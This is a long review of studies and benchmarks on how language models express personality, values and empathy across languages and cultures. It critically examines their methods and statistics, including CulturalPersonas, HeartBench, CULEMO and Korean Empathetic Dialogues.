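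The measures cover social orientation and thinking style. People with an independent social orientation put their own wishes and goals first, while those with an interdependent one give more weight to relationships and shared norms. Analytic thinkers focus on an object and apply formal logic, while holistic thinkers pay more attention to context. Psychologists usually describe Americans as more independent and analytic, and Chinese people as more interdependent and holistic.

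Neither is a Big Five trait, though social orientation is related to personality. An interdependent person tends to hold back an opinion that would disrupt the harmony of a meeting. The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory measures something similar with its fourth factor, interpersonal relatedness. A model could become more interdependent in Chinese without any change in its agreeableness score.

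The tests of social orientation had the models rate statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and choose between pictures of overlapping circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues. The tests of thinking style had them judge whether someone's behaviour came from personality or circumstances, solve logic puzzles and estimate how likely a situation was to change. In a more practical test, described in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT chose an advertising slogan for an insurance company. It tended to choose "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese. When Lu, Song and Zhang told the models in English to answer as a Chinese person, their answers became more like the ones they gave in Chinese.

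Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that this evidence is too narrow. Each of the seven tasks had only 4 to 12 questions, and two models cannot represent all the others. Collecting a hundred responses to each question does not make up for having so few questions, because it shows only how a model answers those questions, not how it would answer others about the same tendency.

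Sun and Wang ran their own version of Lu, Song and Zhang's study with four American and four Chinese models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and a newer ERNIE. Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones based on the psychological research that the original article cites. Each main experiment had 30 to 60 questions, and the models had to give reasons for their answers.

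Averaged over all eight models, the effect of language was below 0.05 standard deviations in each of the three experiments with rating scales, and there was no effect on the logic puzzles. A few individual models did respond to language. Qwen's ratings of the causes of people's behaviour were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, while those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE were slightly lower. Seven of about 32 comparisons within single models were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. Language therefore probably has some effect, but the effect differs between models and tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a general cultural tendency.

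Some of Sun and Wang's own choices may have hidden an effect, however:

- Their sample instructions tell the model not to assume anything about cultural background, and to choose the neutral rating if the scenario lacks detail. This discourages the very thing they were looking for.
- In the experiment on the causes of behaviour, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had already found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones.
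- Their replacement for the questions on social orientation includes an item about how likely two people in conflict are to get on better in future. That seems closer to a belief about change than to interdependence.

The effect disappeared when the critique changed the models, questions and instructions all at once, so it's unclear which change removed it. The original study used versions of GPT-4 and ERNIE from 2023 and early 2024, and newer models may answer more uniformly across languages.

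Sun and Wang report that *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish their critique because it did not challenge the original conclusions strongly enough. This reason is odd, since the critique's main result is that the effect disappears. It is also the journal's judgement, not a reply from Lu, Song and Zhang, and it does not address the new data.

### An American and a Chinese model, in words and pictures

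A later, partly overlapping comparison found larger effects of language, though many were in the wrong direction. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave eight tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, using each company's image generator for the tasks that required drawing. They ran every task 100 times for each combination of company and language. Four other models scored the pictures and free-text answers.

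When the models judged why an employee kept arriving late, Chinese prompts led them to put slightly more weight on collective causes (3.05 against 2.93 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less on the individual (4.68 against 4.74), as research on people would predict. Chinese prompts also produced landscapes with more objects, as East Asian drawings tend to have. But when the models described a picture, they mentioned more objects in English.

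In another task, the models chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because of the relationship between them, while Americans more often pair the two animals. The average score for relational pairing was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04), and Hu and colleagues conclude that language had no effect.

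The separate results suggest otherwise. ERNIE chose relational pairs much less often in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78), the reverse of what people do. Since both models answered equally often, the averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, which matches the human pattern. Averaging the two models cancelled out these sizeable, opposite effects. Sun and Wang's overall averages could hide similar differences, although their results for single models show few large ones.

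In the task closest to personality, the models rated how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. Americans tend to want more excitement and less calm than Chinese people do. As expected, the models rated excited states higher in English than in Chinese (4.52 versus 4.12), but they also rated calm states higher in English (4.93 versus 4.72). In English, ERNIE gave calm states the highest possible rating in all 100 runs.

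Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards relentless positivity, which they argue masks any cultural differences. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing the models with versions that had not yet had that training. The ratings do show that a test can miss a difference because scores are already at the top of the scale. If ERNIE would otherwise have rated calm above excitement in English, a scale that ends at 5 left little room for the difference to appear.

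A model's country of origin didn't predict its responses any better. GPT-4o chose relational pairs more often than ERNIE did, and ERNIE rated excitement higher, but people show the opposite pattern on both measures. The image generators did match the human pattern. When asked to draw themselves succeeding at an important goal, Baidu's produced 41 calm scenes and OpenAI's produced only two. With one company from each country, though, these differences could come from anything that distinguishes the two companies' models.

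### Conversations in English and Japanese

All of these results come from tests, but Nagao and colleagues studied conversation directly in the experiment where GPT-5.2 played a shop assistant or just chatted. The version of GPT-5.2 they used, dated December 2025, is the newest model in any of the experiments described here.

They varied the personality specified in the prompt, the role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and the style (emotional, rational or unspecified), which gave 54 combinations. For each combination, they generated 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate, on a five-point scale, the personality that GPT-5.2 conveyed. They then calculated the typical difference between the English and Japanese averages for the same combination.

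| Trait | Typical difference between English and Japanese | Typical difference between two model judges, English dialogues only |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The right-hand column comes from a check in which a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated the English dialogues again. For every trait except neuroticism, switching the language made no more difference than switching the judge. This is only a rough guide to the size of the language differences, because one judge may be stricter than the other, which would not affect a comparison between languages by a single judge.

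The larger differences appeared in particular situations. When Nagao and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to chat as emotionally as possible, without specifying a personality, it came across as clearly more neurotic in English than in Japanese. When they told it to be an anxious salesperson with a rational style, it seemed calmer in Japanese than in English. A test limited to ordinary chat without style instructions would have missed both differences.

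Style accounted for about 40% of the variation in both agreeableness and conscientiousness across the English dialogues. An emotional style made the model seem more agreeable, and a rational one made it seem more conscientious. So if a prompt sounds slightly more emotional in one language than in another, an experimenter could mistake the effect of style for an effect of language.

The judge's scoring may also have hidden real differences. Gemini received its instructions in English for both sets of dialogues, and may have applied an English speaker's idea of warmth to Japanese politeness. Both speakers in each dialogue were models, so the results are indirect evidence of what a user in Osaka would experience.

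### Is language or nationality the stronger influence?

The best comparison of the effects of language and assigned nationality covers values rather than personality traits. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered 63 questions on topics such as religion, work and sexual morality. The questions came from two international surveys, the World Values Survey and a questionnaire by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. The researchers paired 11 languages with 11 countries and used three main kinds of prompt: in the local language with an instruction to answer as a human, in the local language with an instruction to answer as a person of a given nationality, such as Turkish, and in English with that same nationality instruction.

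Language and nationality changed the answers by similar amounts. On the World Values Survey, the variation between countries (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.16 when only the language varied and 0.18 when only the nationality varied, compared with 0.21 among real people. On Hofstede's questions, it was 0.21 for language and 0.15 for nationality.

But they differed in whether the answers moved in the right direction. The researchers calculated how well the differences between the models' "countries" correlated with the differences between real countries, where 1 would be a perfect match:

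| Prompt | Hofstede's dimensions | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as a human | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, answer as a person from the country | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, answer as a person from the country | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Most of the variation that language produces is therefore unrelated to what people in those countries think. Adding the local language to an assigned nationality even made the match with people's answers worse. This is surprising because the local-language prompts for the World Values Survey used its official translations, so they were closer to what the human respondents had read and should have produced a better match. The German version, for instance, describes casual sex as intercourse with frequently changing partners, which is narrower than the English wording.

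The models matched Iranians better when told to answer in English as an Iranian than when they answered in Persian, but the match was still poor, and their answers remained closer to those of Germans. When they answered in Persian, their pattern of answers across the World Values Survey questions correlated at 0.30 with that of Iranians and at 0.67 with that of Germans. When they answered in English as an Iranian, the figures were 0.42 and 0.63. On average, the models' answers were closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. However, when the models answered in English from an Egyptian or Arab perspective, their answers correlated at 0.67 with those of Iranians and at only 0.39 with those of Germans.

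These results may not apply to personality. Countries differ a great deal on whether abortion or sex before marriage is acceptable, and models' training data contains many discussions of those differences. National differences in agreeableness are small, and people write about them much less. The GPT-4 experiment allows a partial comparison for personality. In that experiment, changing the language could also affect a score more than changing the nationality did, as with conscientiousness, or move it in the opposite direction, as with extraversion.

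Assigning a nationality can also make a model answer with a caricature. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that Gemini, asked to think of an ideal job as a Dutch person, described organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories, with an occasional stop for a craft beer. Llama, playing a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade". A questionnaire that accepts only numbers would not reveal this, nor would a high correlation with the Dutch or Russian averages.

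## How is a benchmark of personality across cultures built?

A caricature such as the Dutch windmill guide is easier to spot when a model has to say what it would do in a particular situation. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) introduces CulturalPersonas, a benchmark that uses such situations for Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method that lets researchers compare models.

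### From academic articles to 3,000 questions

GPT-4o did nearly all the writing, in these steps:

1. For each country, Dey and colleagues collected 30 highly cited academic articles from psychology, anthropology and cultural studies.
2. They asked GPT-4o for ten sentences about the core values of people in that country. A search program found the five most relevant documents and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.
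3. For each of these ten norms, GPT-4o wrote ten everyday scenarios.
4. For each scenario, it wrote five questions, one for each Big Five trait.
5. For each question, it wrote five answers, ranging from a high to a low level of the trait.

The benchmark has 500 questions per country and 3,000 in total. GPT-4o also checked its own scenarios, questions and answers, and rewrote those it flagged as inadequate.

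One Brazilian norm concerns the social importance of football. In the scenario GPT-4o wrote for it, a player misses a crucial shot in a local match in Rio and has to face his teammates and the crowd. The agreeableness question asks how he might win back the team's trust. The most agreeable answer is that he admits the mistake openly, and the least agreeable is that he avoids eye contact and deflects the blame. This question is much more concrete than the statement "Sympathize with others' feelings", but it is less clear which trait it measures, because a player who admits his mistake may be conscientious rather than agreeable.

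Another Brazilian item has the same problem. The norm is *jeitinho*, a knack for improvising quick solutions. Lucas is stuck in traffic before an important meeting, so he takes side streets that only locals know. The openness question is whether he would stop at a street festival on the way. *Jeitinho* explains the shortcut but has little to do with whether he stops. Stopping could make him late, so a low score might reflect conscientiousness rather than low openness. Elsewhere in the article, Dey and colleagues use nearly the same situation, a festival on the way to work an hour before a meeting, to illustrate extraversion.

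For each country, two students who had grown up there checked the material. They reviewed all ten norms, but only 10 of the 100 scenarios and 50 of the 500 questions. According to Dey and colleagues, the students agreed with each other at least 90% of the time on every task. Two people who each approved 95% of the items at random would also agree about 90% of the time, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. Dey and colleagues report raw agreement because the usual correction for chance is undefined when annotators approve everything.

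The article contains at least one error. The cultural norm in its sample item for Saudi Arabia is a sentence from an answer about family dinners in India. This may be a copying mistake in the article, but if the data contains similar mistakes, checking one question in ten would miss many of them.

### Turning answers into scores

Before each test, Dey and colleagues told the model to imagine that it was born and raised in the country and practised many of its traditions. They named two of the ten norms as examples. The model then answered in one of two formats.

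In the multiple-choice format, Dey and colleagues read the probability that the model assigned to each answer and drew answers at random with those probabilities. If a model playing Lucas gives 60% to a quick look at the festival and 40% to driving on, he will stop in about six draws out of ten. Drawing one answer to every question produces a set of trait scores for one simulated person. For each country, they simulated as many people as there were in the human sample, from 98 for Saudi Arabia to 212,625 for the United States.

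In the free-text format, the model writes a sentence or two, and a program compares them with the five prepared answers. The program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. If *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the similarities to the five answers, the probability of answer *i* is

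*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*₅))

Scores drawn from these probabilities then serve as the model's results.

A serious weakness of the formula is that it usually gives all five answers on a scale nearly the same probability. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, explains that this happens because a reply's similarities to the answers usually lie within 0.05 to 0.10 of one another, even when the answers have opposite meanings. Vera Pichardo proposes stretching the similarities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then dividing them by a small number such as 0.2 before applying the formula.

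The table shows the effect of both methods when the model, answering as Lucas, writes that it would have a quick look round and then drive on. The similarity values are invented but typical.

| Prepared answer (abridged) | Openness score | Similarity | Probability, published formula | Probability after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely take time to explore | 5 | 0.86 | 20.0% | 5.9% |
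| Explore quickly | 4 | 0.90 | 20.8% | 71.5% |
| Glance around briefly | 3 | 0.88 | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Probably drive on | 2 | 0.84 | 19.6% | 1.7% |
| Stick to the route | 1 | 0.82 | 19.2% | 0.5% |
| **Average score** | | | **3.0** | **3.8** |

Even a reply that repeated the top answer word for word and had no similarity to the other four would average only 3.5 under the published formula. If the benchmark's code follows that formula, almost every reply averages close to 3, with individual draws scattered over the whole scale.

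Dey and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human ratings of 540 replies and found correlations between 0.61 and 0.73, depending on the country. This shows that the method puts replies in roughly the right order, but not that the scores are the right size, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale. For example, scores of 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 correlate perfectly with ratings of 1, 3 and 5.

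Comparing free text with prepared answers can work in principle. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) uses a related method for product surveys. Vera Pichardo reports that its results closely matched the distribution of 9,300 real consumers' responses. With stretching, Vera Pichardo's own version produced the expected score in about two-thirds of 69 test cases and was within one point in 91%.

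### Measuring the distance from real people

Dey and colleagues compare the model's scores with a human reference distribution, the spread of scores in a sample of people from the same country. Comparing only averages would miss how much the scores vary. Suppose three people score 2, 3 and 4 on openness, and three runs of a model score 3, 3 and 3. Both averages are 3, but only the people's scores vary.

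The Wasserstein distance captures this. If we think of each set of scores as a pile of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. For two equally large sets of scores, we sort both, pair them off and average the differences:

(|2 − 3| + |3 − 3| + |4 − 3|) ÷ 3 = 0.67

A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical. Runs that scored 1, 3 and 5 would also be 0.67 away from the people, so the distance alone is not enough to tell whether a model's characters vary too little or too much. Runs that scored 3, 4 and 5 would have the right spread but the wrong average, and their distance would be 1.

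Dey and colleagues also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It compares the share of each group at or below each score and takes the largest difference. In the first example, it is one-third, because one person in three scores 2 or less and no run does.

### The people in the reference sample

The human scores come from John Johnson's online data for the IPIP-NEO, a long Big Five questionnaire. The data are convenient because they are free and cover many countries, but they do not represent national populations. Kajonius and Mac Giolla describe the participants as volunteers who found a university website through search engines or word of mouth and wanted feedback on their personality. The average age was 28 in the part of the data they analysed. Participants named the country they felt they belonged to most, which was not necessarily where they lived.

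The samples for some countries are also small. Dey and colleagues had 2,841 people for India, 927 for South Africa, 661 for Brazil, 398 for Japan and 98 for Saudi Arabia. Kajonius and Mac Giolla left out countries with samples of 1,000 or fewer, which excluded Brazil, Japan and Saudi Arabia. With 98 people, the margin of error for a national average is about 0.20 standard deviations either way, without counting any bias from who volunteered. National averages typically differ from the overall average by less than that, so chance could easily hide a real difference in the Saudi sample or produce a false one.

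Dey and colleagues may also have mislabelled the data. They report using 307,313 responses to the 120-question version of the test, but *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019) lists 307,313 cases for the 300-question version and 619,150 for the 120-question version. Both versions measure the same traits, so the mistake would not invalidate the comparison, but the 120-question file would have provided bigger samples. Kajonius and Mac Giolla found 1,665 South Africans in it, even after restricting the ages to 19–69.

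### How much closer are the models to people?

Dey and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. All three are small models from 2024, so the results are more useful for judging the benchmark than for judging current assistants. The models also took three ordinary questionnaires (the Big Five Inventory, or BFI, and two lengths of the IPIP) and two sets of scenarios written for language models, TRAIT and Big5Chat. The table shows how much smaller the Wasserstein distance was with CulturalPersonas than with each of these tests, averaged over the three models.

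| Country | BFI | IPIP-120 | IPIP-300 | TRAIT | Big5Chat | TRAIT, free text | Big5Chat, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 19.1% | 24.5% | 20.2% | 26.1% | 22.0% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| India | 14.8% | 16.0% | 14.6% | 26.8% | 23.7% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Japan | 16.0% | 23.0% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 32.8% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 21.1% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 24.3% | 24.4% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
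| South Africa | 25.9% | 22.6% | 19.8% | 30.0% | 32.9% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| United States | 12.2% | 17.2% | 18.3% | 16.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 4.2% |

The article's headline figure, a reduction of over 20%, fits the multiple-choice results, which average 23%, but not the free-text results, which average 9%. Dey and colleagues attribute the smaller free-text reduction to the difficulty of expressing a trait in one's own words. The scoring formula may also contribute, because it gives similar scores whatever the model writes.

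The averages also hide large differences between traits. For example, the distance for Japan was 87.7% smaller with CulturalPersonas than with TRAIT for extraversion, but only 3.6% smaller for neuroticism.

GPT-4o-mini matched people most closely overall, although Llama-3-8B did better for India. Qwen2-7B did particularly poorly for Brazil and South Africa. GPT-4o-mini may have had an advantage because GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, wrote the questions.

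### Is a smaller distance a better result?

Dey and colleagues treat the smaller distances as evidence that their scenarios bring out personality better than existing tests do, but smaller distances might instead mean that the scenarios are worse at detecting a model's errors. If a model portrays Brazilians badly, for example, a good test should show a large distance between the model's answers and those of Brazilians.

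To tell these apart, we would need people's answers to the questions the models were asked. Instead, the people in the reference sample rated short statements about themselves, while the models chose what to do in scenarios, such as whether to stop at a festival. A score of 4 on one test may not mean the same amount of openness as a 4 on the other, which is again the problem of measurement invariance. Among the six tests, the IPIP questionnaires come closest to asking models and people the same questions, and they show larger distances than CulturalPersonas. Having a few hundred Brazilians answer the 500 Brazilian questions would help a lot in settling the matter.

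Answer formats differ too. Big5Chat has two answers per question, scored 1 and 5, while CulturalPersonas uses all five points of the scale. The wider range alone could bring CulturalPersonas scores closer to those of people who could choose any number from 1 to 5.

Comparing the spreads is harder to defend. Human scores vary because people differ, and an agreeable person tends to give agreeable answers to many questions. Scores from repeated runs of one model vary because of random draws, which largely cancel out over a long test. If the draws are independent and each answer has a standard deviation of one point, the standard deviation of the average is 0.35 points for 8 answers, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. A model's distance from people therefore depends partly on the length of the test.

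The results show some sign of this. The average reduction is 18% compared with the BFI (8 to 10 questions per trait), about 21% compared with the two IPIP tests (24 and 60), and 26% compared with TRAIT (1,000). But length can't be the whole explanation, because CulturalPersonas has 100 questions per trait and still did better than the much shorter BFI.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, provide direct evidence that repeated runs of a model do not behave like a population. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions. In people, the profile accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. In the models, it produced variation equal to 62% of that same human variation with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Rerunning the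 same prompt added only 12% as much variation as the profile leaves unexplained in people. The questions were not about personality, but a prompt that gives only a country and two norms is even less likely to produce a varied population.

Option probabilities have further problems as a stand-in for a population. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they concentrate on a few answers, especially in models trained on human feedback. Models are better at describing a distribution in words than at producing answers that follow it. For this reason, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) has models state the distribution of opinions directly. This method could also work for personality, although it would measure what a model knows about Brazilians rather than how it plays a Brazilian.

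A model can also resemble a group by accident. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models of all sizes came out closest to whichever groups had evenly balanced answers. The free-text formula could produce a similar effect. If it spreads every model's scores almost evenly from 1 to 5, every model will seem to fit best the groups whose scores are most spread out.

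### What happens without the cultural prompt?

In another experiment, Dey and colleagues removed the country name and the two norms from the prompt but kept the scenarios. The distance from the Brazilian sample rose by 31.2% on average. It also rose for the other countries, with the smallest increase for the United States. Perhaps the models already answer somewhat like Americans when the prompt doesn't name a country.

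The prompt changed the tone of the free-text replies. Without it, a model asked to comment on a colleague's presentation said directly which section was in the wrong place. When the prompt said that the model came from Japan and that group harmony matters there, the model thanked the colleague and offered to discuss some feedback in private.

This experiment shows that the prompt affects the answers, but not which part of the prompt matters. Naming the country might have been enough. The norms might also have worked as hints, because GPT-4o wrote the questions from the same list. If the benchmark kept all ten norms, 100 of the 500 questions for each country came from the two in the prompt. The other tests used the same prompt, but their questions did not come from those norms. A fairer test would name the country alone, or use norms that GPT-4o did not use to write the questions.

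Dey and colleagues say they chose two norms instead of all ten because long prompts can make models perform worse. This is a sensible reason to keep the prompt short, but it does not address the overlap.

Some of the apparent cultural fit may also be cliché. When asked how it would respond after upsetting a colleague, GPT-4o-mini, playing a Japanese person, wrote that it would bow deeply. Dey and colleagues count this as the most culturally appropriate of its answers, but bowing is weak evidence of how agreeable somebody is. As an American, the model offered to fix its mistake, and as a South African, it promised to take responsibility and find a positive way forward. A reader would struggle to guess either nationality from those replies.

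CulturalPersonas is entirely in English. Dey and colleagues argue that this separates culture from language, and note that models are trained on little text in languages such as Zulu and Xhosa. Their defence is reasonable, particularly since language and nationality can push a model's scores in opposite directions and the reference sample also answered in English. However, the benchmark does not measure how a model responds to a Brazilian who writes in Portuguese.

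They also acknowledge that a country is a crude stand-in for a culture, that academic articles are only one source of norms, and that a single round of questions cannot show whether a model stays in character. They do not discuss how a population differs from repeated runs of one model, or the size of the Saudi sample.

### HeartBench, a benchmark built in China

*HeartBench* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from Chinese conversations instead of a list of countries. A team from the Chinese company Ant Group and three universities used counselling dialogues, online material and books to create 296 test conversations of up to nine turns. The conversations are about personal growth, friendships, work, family and intimate relationships. The models reply to a person with a problem instead of playing someone of a given nationality, so the test is much closer to what an assistant does for its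 users.

The benchmark has five dimensions, divided into 15 capabilities:

- **Personality:** warmth, curiosity and self-awareness, among others
- **Emotion:** recognising, understanding and helping to manage complex feelings
- **Sociality:** taking the initiative and building rapport
- **Morality:** reasoning about ethical dilemmas
- **Motivation:** working out what lies behind a person's words and giving consistent reasons

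HeartBench uses "personality" in a different sense from the Big Five. It always gives a higher score for more warmth and more curiosity, whereas the Big Five doesn't treat a trait such as introversion as a fault. Its target is an ideal set by experts, not the average Chinese person.

More than 20 specialists in psychology and anthropology identified the moments in a conversation where a professional would respond differently from a layperson. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then turned their general principles into yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, 2,818 in total. One criterion is whether the reply explicitly validates the user's feeling of guilt. Liu and colleagues dropped criteria that every model met in a trial run, and kept only those that a panel of four senior experts approved unanimously.

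Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judges the replies. It decides whether a reply meets each criterion and has to explain why. A formula then converts the points for each dimension into a score:

score = ln(points − minimum + 1) ÷ ln(maximum − minimum + 1)

The logarithm makes the first few points count most, so a model gains less by adding more comforting phrases. On a dimension scored from 0 to 9 points, a reply with 4 points scores ln 5 ÷ ln 10, or 0.70, and a reply with 3 points scores 0.60. Liu and colleagues report that the best of the 13 models reached only about 60% of the experts' ideal. On a dimension like this one, a reply needs only a third of the points to score 60%.

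Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall. Most models were fluent but weak at curiosity, humour and taking the initiative. They tended to offer general advice when a follow-up question would have been better, and some agreed to be a lonely user's lifelong partner without exploring the loneliness.

On the 84 hardest conversations, the average score was 43.49, compared with 59.94 on the others. Liu and colleagues call this a 37.8% decline, but it is 27%; they seem to have divided by the lower score. They picked the hard conversations because leading models did badly on them, so some decline was inevitable.

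The ranking deserves some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria, judged the replies and was one of the models ranked. In a blind check on 30% of the data, its judgements matched the majority of human experts on 87% of the criteria. This is good evidence that it applies the criteria much as people would, but its judgements on the other 13% could still favour its own style. A footnote also describes GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as "placeholders" included on the basis of expected performance. Taken literally, this would mean that their scores are not measurements, although the article discusses them in detail as if they were.

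Using Chinese conversations also does not guarantee that a benchmark judges replies by a Chinese standard. HeartBench penalises phrases such as "You should" and rewards invitations such as "How do you feel about…?", a preference that many Western counsellors share. Liu and colleagues do not report asking ordinary Chinese users which style they find warmer. HeartBench also cannot show whether a model is warmer in Chinese than in English, because it has no counterpart in another language. Translating it would not be enough to create a counterpart, since experts elsewhere might disagree about what a good reply is.

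## Does the empathy in a model's replies fit the culture of the person it answers?

HeartBench awards more points for more warmth, but a reply can be too warm for the recipient. To answer the grieving man well, a model has to recognise what he feels, judge what kind of reply suits him, and write that reply. Researchers have mostly tested these tasks separately, which is useful because a model can recognise grief correctly and still say too much about it.

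### Recognising what someone feels

*CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 short questions about how you would feel in a given situation. At least five people in each of six countries answered them in their own language, choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. The majority answer in each country counted as correct for that country. The models then answered the same questions after being told in one sentence where they lived.

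These are some of the correct answers, with GPT-4's in the last column:

| Situation | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico | GPT-4, for all six countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You did not tip the waiter | guilt | neutral | neutral | guilt | guilt | guilt | guilt |
| Your parents arranged your marriage without asking you | anger | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | anger |
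| A medical school accepted you | joy | joy | neutral | joy | joy | joy | joy |

With questions in English, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 40% for India to 64% for Mexico. Belay and colleagues conclude that models understand some cultures better than others, but for some countries most of the correct answers are "neutral". For Germany the share is 87%, so a program that always answered "neutral" would beat all 11 models, the best of which scored 72%. For the United Arab Emirates, the same program would score 58%, against 55% for GPT-4.

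Most Germans would probably feel something about getting into medical school. The German respondents may have taken "neutral" to mean that a reaction would be ordinary, or some may have wanted to finish quickly. Either way, rating scales in personality surveys have a similar problem. The neutral answers also distort the comparison between countries. Germany and the UAE agreed on 55% of the questions, one of the two highest figures for any pair, but two unrelated sets of answers with that many neutrals would agree on about half.

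*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder material, using situations that people from different cultures would read differently. A scene with white lanterns, for example, suggests mourning to many East Asians and a peaceful or festive evening to others. Native speakers of seven languages chose from 14 emotions for each situation. On the text-only questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average accuracy, at 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English and 30% in Japanese.

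Scores are low partly because Dai and colleagues dropped every situation for which a panel of three models gave the same answer in all languages, so the pattern of errors is more informative. In the Japanese text questions, models typically chose embarrassment or sadness about 20 percentage points less often than Japanese people did. In all the languages, they leaned towards more agitated states such as anger, fear and surprise. A model that mistakes embarrassment for fear is likely to offer more comfort than the person wants.

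*Multilingual, Not Multicultural* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2025) introduced Korean Empathetic Dialogues, a benchmark that uses conversations instead of one-line situations. It adapts EmpatheticDialogues, an English collection sorted by 32 emotions. GPT-4o drafted the translations, and two of the researchers, both native Koreans, then decided whether each dialogue could stay as it was, needed a new context or made no sense in Korea. They rewrote the usable ones and discussed each until they agreed. For example, an American might wish a friend lots of birthday presents, while a Korean might ask whether she had seaweed soup, a traditional birthday dish, that morning. The finished benchmark has 1,280 dialogues, 40 for each emotion.

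The models had to name the main emotion in each dialogue:

| Model | English dialogues | Korean dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2% | 41.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.4% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.7% | 25.7% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 31.4% | 30.3% |
| Average | 36.8% | 32.7% |

All five models did worse in Korean, although the drops for Llama and EXAONE are small enough to be due to chance. The Korean company LG trained EXAONE on a large amount of Korean text.

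Lee and colleagues also wrote 80 new dialogues, half about *jeong*, the attachment that grows between people through shared experience and mutual care, and half about *han*, a mixture of suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing rooted in Korean history. When the answer options gave only the two names, the models almost never chose them correctly. With definitions from a Korean dictionary, average accuracy rose to 17.7% for *jeong* and 13.5% for *han*.

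Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that models match words without understanding the culture. They may be right, but each of these dialogues has only one correct answer, while other dialogues can have several, so a model that picks "caring" for a scene about *jeong* gets no credit. No independent group of Koreans took the test, so we do not know how often they would have picked "caring" too.

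### Judging which reply fits

Linguists often study politeness with a discourse completion task, which describes a situation and asks what the respondent would say next. In 2025, researchers in Seoul gave such a task to 40 Korean speakers and a dozen models, running each model 40 times. The 12 situations varied in hierarchy (parent and child, or friends of the same age), intimacy (a distant acquaintance, a moderately close friend or a very close one) and emotional tone (good or bad news).

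In one of them, a distant acquaintance has spent half a year at an English language school and still can't introduce herself in English. She is angry about the wasted money. The respondent can choose among these replies or write a new one:

- a: You must be upset, but why not keep at it a little longer?
- b: The same, with the addition that the speaker has been through it too.
- c: More sympathy, and a suggestion to try another school.
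- d: A long reply that says her anger is natural, discusses what may have gone wrong with the teaching, and recommends another school, daily practice or repeating simple sentences.

A person wrote reply b, the researchers shortened it to make a and lengthened it to make c, and a language model wrote d. Across the 12 situations, replies a to d averaged 9, 14, 25 and 43 words respectively.

The Korean speakers preferred longer replies between parents and children, especially when a parent was comforting or congratulating a child. They preferred shorter replies between friends, and the shortest between very close friends. Whether the news was good or bad made little difference to the length they preferred. Most of the models leaned much more towards d, a reply about three times as long as the ordinary human one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the Korean pattern, with a correlation of 0.52,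 while GPT-4o's was only 0.12.

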